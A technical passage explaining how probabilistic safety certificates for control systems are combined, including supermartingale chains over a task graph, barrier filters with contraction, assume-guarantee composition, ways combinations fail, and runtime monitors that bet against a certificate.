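Any method for systems without noise can supply that half, including a barrier certificate. In the running example, the noise-free system is x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t), and the barrier |x| − 0.5 shows that it stays within |x| ≤ 0.5. This leaves room for a tube of radius 0.5, for which the bound 2 exp(−r²/(2s²)) adds up to a poor 0.34 over 20 steps. The barrier |x| − 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ follows the noise-free system exactly and leaves room for a radius of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ, which reduces the total to the 0.000011 found earlier.

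Liu and colleagues tested the method on a unicycle, a simple vehicle described by its position and heading, which had to drive past three round obstacles under random noise and a bounded steering disturbance. They enlarged the obstacles by the tube's radius for δ = 0.001 and computed rectangles that contain every state the noise-free vehicle can reach. No rectangle touched an enlarged obstacle over five time units, which guarantees that the noisy vehicle avoids the obstacles for that time with at least 99.9% probability. All 5,000 simulated noisy runs also avoided them, which puts the failure probability for the sampled starting states below 0.06%, with 95% confidence. The tube formula requires the closed loop to contract. The paper takes the controller and its parameters from earlier work, so a reviewer would have to check the contraction rate there.

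In the other experiment, the chain of three masses, a planner chooses the actions. The theorem compares two trajectories that receive the same actions, so the planner must plan for the noise-free system and apply those actions to the real one. If it replans from the measured state, a new tube begins there with its own failure probability. A hundred new plans with δ = 0.002 each would bring the total to 0.2.

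### Chaining supermartingales along a task graph

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) divides a long task into reach-avoid tasks and trains a policy and a RASM for each. The tasks form an acyclic graph in which each node is a region of states and each edge is the task of getting from one region to another while avoiding certain states. Several edges may lead to the same node, which allows alternative routes.

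The algorithm takes a required probability p and works through the nodes in an order in which every edge points forward:

1. Give the starting node the probability 1.
2. For the next node, find the earlier nodes that have an edge to it and a probability of at least p.
3. For each of these edges, search for the highest probability that the RASM method can certify.
4. Multiply that number by the probability of the edge's first node, and give the new node the highest product.
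5. Repeat until the final node has a probability. If it is at least p, return the policies along the best route.

The second step saves training time. Multiplying by further probabilities cannot raise the result, so a node whose probability is already below p cannot be part of a successful route. The product is valid because each RASM starts from the whole region where the previous one may end.

The test environment is a square divided into nine rooms, with walls that the agent must not touch. The agent starts in one corner room and must reach the room in the opposite corner. Training a single policy for the whole journey gave no guarantee at all. The algorithm found a route with three edges:

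| Edge | Certified probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Room (0,0) to room (0,1) | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Room (0,1) to room (2,1) | 61.5% | 44.5% |
| Room (2,1) to room (2,2) | 74.5% | 33% |

A 33% guarantee is too low for deploying a robot, though the true probability is probably much higher, since the simulated runs shown in the paper never touched a wall. To guarantee 99% over three edges, each edge needs about 99.67%. The logarithmic RASMs of Badings and colleagues reach such values on other tasks with two state variables, but nobody has yet reported a chain built from them. The paper with the 33% guarantee also shows that a person might divide the task badly, because the simplest route, through the room at the bottom right, could not be verified.

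Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for a single RASM. If the expected next value of V is at most γV outside the target, with γ < 1, and V takes at least N steps to reach λ = 1/(1−p), then the failure probability is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ. The proof applies the maximal inequality to V(x(t))/γᵗ, which is at least λ/γᴺ when V reaches λ.

The paper calculates N as (λ−1)/(LΔ), rounded down, where Δ is the largest possible step and L is the Lipschitz constant of V. Its illustration for the nine rooms uses γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.1 and L = 5, and reports a success probability of 0.99999 for λ = 1,000, compared with 0.999 from the old bound. These values cannot occur together, because the square is three units wide and with L = 5 the function V can rise by at most 30 between any two points, far less than λ = 1,000 requires. N also cannot exceed the number of steps the system needs to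 get from the initial set to the unsafe set. The theorem is correct, but if a wall is half a unit away, N is at most 5 and the failure bound improves by only 5%.

In the running example, a Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so only N = 1 can be used. With γ = 0.91, taking N = 1 lowers the failure bound for cosh(10x)/cosh(5) from 0.0067 to 0.0061.

A single certificate can replace a chain of certificates. Neustroev and colleagues' reach-avoid-stay certificate uses one function to cover both reaching the target and staying there, and Henzinger and colleagues' certificate covers any ω-regular requirement. A chain is easier to repair, though, because changing one room affects only the edges that pass through it.

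### A tracking controller with a barrier filter

Another combination uses a contraction-based controller to follow the plan and a safety filter to replace any action that violates a barrier condition. The filter changes the closed loop, so a contraction rate proved without the filter may no longer hold.

Consider a robot in the plane with ẋ = u that should hold its position at x* = (3, 0). The tracking controller u₀ = x* − x contracts at rate 1. Now put a round obstacle of radius 1 at the origin and add a filter with h = |x|² − 1. When the robot is at the obstacle's left side, the filter removes the part of u₀ that points into the obstacle and leaves the part along its edge. If φ is the robot's angle around the obstacle, measured from the point (−1, 0), then on the edge

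φ̇ = 3 sin φ.

Two robots that start just above and just below (−1, 0) therefore move apart, initially at rate 3, and pass the obstacle on opposite sides. A robot that starts exactly at (−1, 0) stays there. No metric makes the filtered system contracting, because the system has two resting points, (−1, 0) and the goal, and contraction would require the distance between them to shrink.

A safety filter for a flat wall weakens the contraction guarantee less. Let ẋ = u + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, a wall at x = 1, a planned position c and nominal control u₀ = c − x. A filter that allows for the disturbance requires u ≤ κ(1 − x) − 0.1. Where the filter acts, the closed loop contracts at rate κ instead of 1. With κ = 0.1, the guaranteed tube radius grows from 0.1 to 1.

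The simplest way to keep the original rate is to prove that the filter never acts inside the tube. The closed loop then behaves as it would without the filter until a run leaves the tube. For the wall and κ = 0.5, the filter never acts inside the tube if the planned position is at least 0.3 from the wall. For κ = 0.1, the distance rises to at least 1.9 because a smaller κ makes the filter intervene earlier.

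If the plan has to pass closer, the designer can apply the filter to the planned state x* and action u*, using the safe set shrunk by the tube's radius. The tracking controller then follows the corrected plan. Shrinking the safe set is set erosion again, and Liu and colleagues name control barrier functions as one way to enforce the constraint on the noise-free trajectory. A control contraction metric works for every feasible path, so correcting the plan does not change the contraction rate. The actuators must still have enough force left for the tracking corrections.

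The designer can also prove contraction directly for the filtered loop with the wall, but not with the round obstacle. Because the filter switches on abruptly, the verifier needs a method that handles nonsmooth controllers, such as that of Li and colleagues.

### Splitting the state space into cases

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA outlines a more general way to combine certificates. This method divides an infinite and possibly unbounded state space into finitely many cases, so that each remaining proof concerns only a compact region and a single certificate can complete it. Noetherian induction organises the cases, letting the proof of each one use the results for earlier cases, provided that no chain of earlier and earlier cases goes on forever. The task graph is an example because it has no cycles, and the thesis cites the paper on it as promising work in this direction.

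In the running example, the split removes the unbounded part. A run with |x| ≥ 1 has failed and one with |x| ≤ 0.3 has reached the target, so only the states in between need a certificate. If the cases divide the starting states, the overall bound is the worst of the individual bounds. Over 20 steps, cosh(20x)/cosh(20) bounds the probability of failure by 0.000075 for runs starting in |x| ≤ 0.3 and by 0.00012 for runs starting in the rest of the initial set, so the bound for the whole set is 0.00012.

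Cases that lead back to each other need more care. In the running example, the system can leave the target after reaching it. It would be circular to argue that the target is safe because the neighbouring region is safe, and that the neighbouring region is safe because the system returns to the target. Adding the number of remaining steps to the state removes the circularity, because a claim about k steps then depends only on claims about k − 1 steps.

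An appendix to the thesis asks whether safety proofs for components can yield a safety proof for the whole system. Work funded by ARIA has since answered part of that question. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), each component has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The proof for one component has two parts:

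- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

To combine components, one has to show that their guarantees, together with the assumption about outside inputs, imply every component's assumption. The safety of the whole system follows. For instance, let

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.2 y(t), y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t) + 0.2 x(t).

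The first component keeps |x| ≤ 0.5 if |y| ≤ 0.5, and the second keeps |y| ≤ 0.5 if |x| ≤ 0.5. The argument is not circular, because each component's bound at the next step depends on the other's bound at the present step. By induction, if both components start within their bounds, they stay within them.

Capucci and Myers prove the rule using category theory, so one proof covers discrete machines, partially observable Markov processes and differential equations with inputs. It also covers Lyapunov functions for input-to-state stability, where the size of the input limits how far the state can stray. A second rule transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one if the simplification preserves the dynamics. In the basic form above, claims are either true or false, so a user would still need to add up the components' failure probabilities separately. Capucci and Myers leave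 practical implementation to future work.

ARIA also funds a theory project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. In her programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann recommends both the task-graph paper and Capucci and Myers's paper, but a library of results for combining certificates is still one of the programme's goals. The task-graph paper predates the programme and had European funding. The 2024 proposal therefore has a proven theory for some kinds of combination, but does not yet have a tool that splits a real system into cases and assembles the certificates.

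### How combinations fail

Each certificate in a combination can be valid while the combined claim is false. The usual causes are mismatches that no check of a single certificate would reveal:

- The certificates concern different controllers. A barrier certificate for u = −0.5x and a RASM for u = −0.2x do not add up to a claim about either. They can follow one another if the software really does switch controllers on arrival.
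- The models contradict each other. If the RASM assumes Gaussian noise and the barrier certificate assumes |w| ≤ 0.1, no disturbance satisfies both, and the combined claim applies to no system.
- The distances use different norms. The 2026 tube of Liu and colleagues has its radius in the metric M(t), while a map of obstacles uses metres. With M = I/4, where I is the identity matrix, a radius of 0.4 in the metric is 0.8 metres.
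- The time steps differ. Twenty steps of 0.1 seconds cover two seconds, which is not enough if the planner's 20 steps take one second each. A bound for sampled times also does not cover the motion between them.
- There is a gap between phases. If the second certificate starts from |x| ≤ 0.25 but the first phase ends in |x| ≤ 0.3, the product is invalid. Shrinking the first target does not always work, since cosh(10x)/cosh(5) rises on average at |x| = 0.25. Enlarging the second initial set is easier here.
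- All the certificates share one wrong assumption. If gusts persist from one step to the next, every certificate that assumes independent noise loses its proof at once, however many there are.

The last problem also affects backup systems. If a main controller and its backup each fail with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.0001 only if the failures are independent. A wrong assumption about the noise can make both fail, and without proof of independence, the only safe bound on the probability that both fail is 0.01.

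To avoid mismatches, the designer can write one description of the closed loop, with its units, time step and noise, and have every verifier read from it. The description should also include the rule for switching between controllers.

### Certificates and tests in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A certificate can support one step of that argument, such as the claim that the two-phase task fails with probability at most 0.0068 if the model is right. The case also needs evidence that the model is right, that the machine runs the verified controller and that the unsafe set contains everything that could cause harm.

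Much of this evidence comes from tests. Engineers can measure disturbances to check that Gaussian noise is weak enough for a certificate, but they must also test whether the noise is roughly Gaussian and independent from step to step. Trials of the finished machine check all the assumptions together, including unstated ones.

Trials can also support the final number directly. If 175 trials of the two-phase task all succeed, the success probability is at least 0.983 with 95% confidence, as long as the trials are representative of later use. For the running example, these trials are probably less work than a certificate. But showing with the same confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A certificate is valuable in that case, provided the evidence for the model is equally strong. Otherwise doubts about the model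 determine the result, as they did above.

Dalrymple's thesis criticises the use of red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke failures, to decide whether to release an AI model. Its plan still includes red-teaming so that people can find gaps in the specification and add requirements. These positions are compatible because a proof cannot reveal a hazard that its specification omits.

Testing can continue after deployment. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, describe a monitor that tests a certificate's own condition while the system runs. The monitor for the running example in the previous section compared two specific noise levels, whereas this one needs no guess about how the model might be wrong. It works like a gambler who bets against the certificate:

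1. It starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake between 0 and 1.
2. It observes the next state and computes how much V changed compared with the change that the certificate allows on average.
3. It scales this difference so that the score is never below −1, and multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score.
4. It sounds an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/δ.

As long as the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero so, by the same argument as for the earlier monitor, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

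In the paper's example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 at each step and slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. Its distance to the target, V, should therefore fall by 0.005 per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the expected score is zero under the model. Between distances 7 and 3 from the target, the ground slopes and the real robot slips more often than the model predicts.

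If the slip probability on the slope is 0.45, a monitor that always stakes everything multiplies its wealth by about 1.1 per step in the long run. Starting from 1, its wealth would reach 1,000 after about 74 steps. But the robot starts at distance 10 and takes about 600 steps to reach the slope, and by then the monitor would have lost practically all its wealth. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore divide the starting wealth among many betting strategies that begin at different times. Some give more weight to recent observations or to those from nearby states, which improved the detection of local violations in their experiments.

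An alarm means that the certificate's condition has probably failed, but the robot may still be safe. With a slip probability of 0.45, for example, the robot still moves forward by 0.001 per step on average and will reach its target. After an alarm, the operator can switch to the backup controller and then look for a certificate that accounts for the slope.
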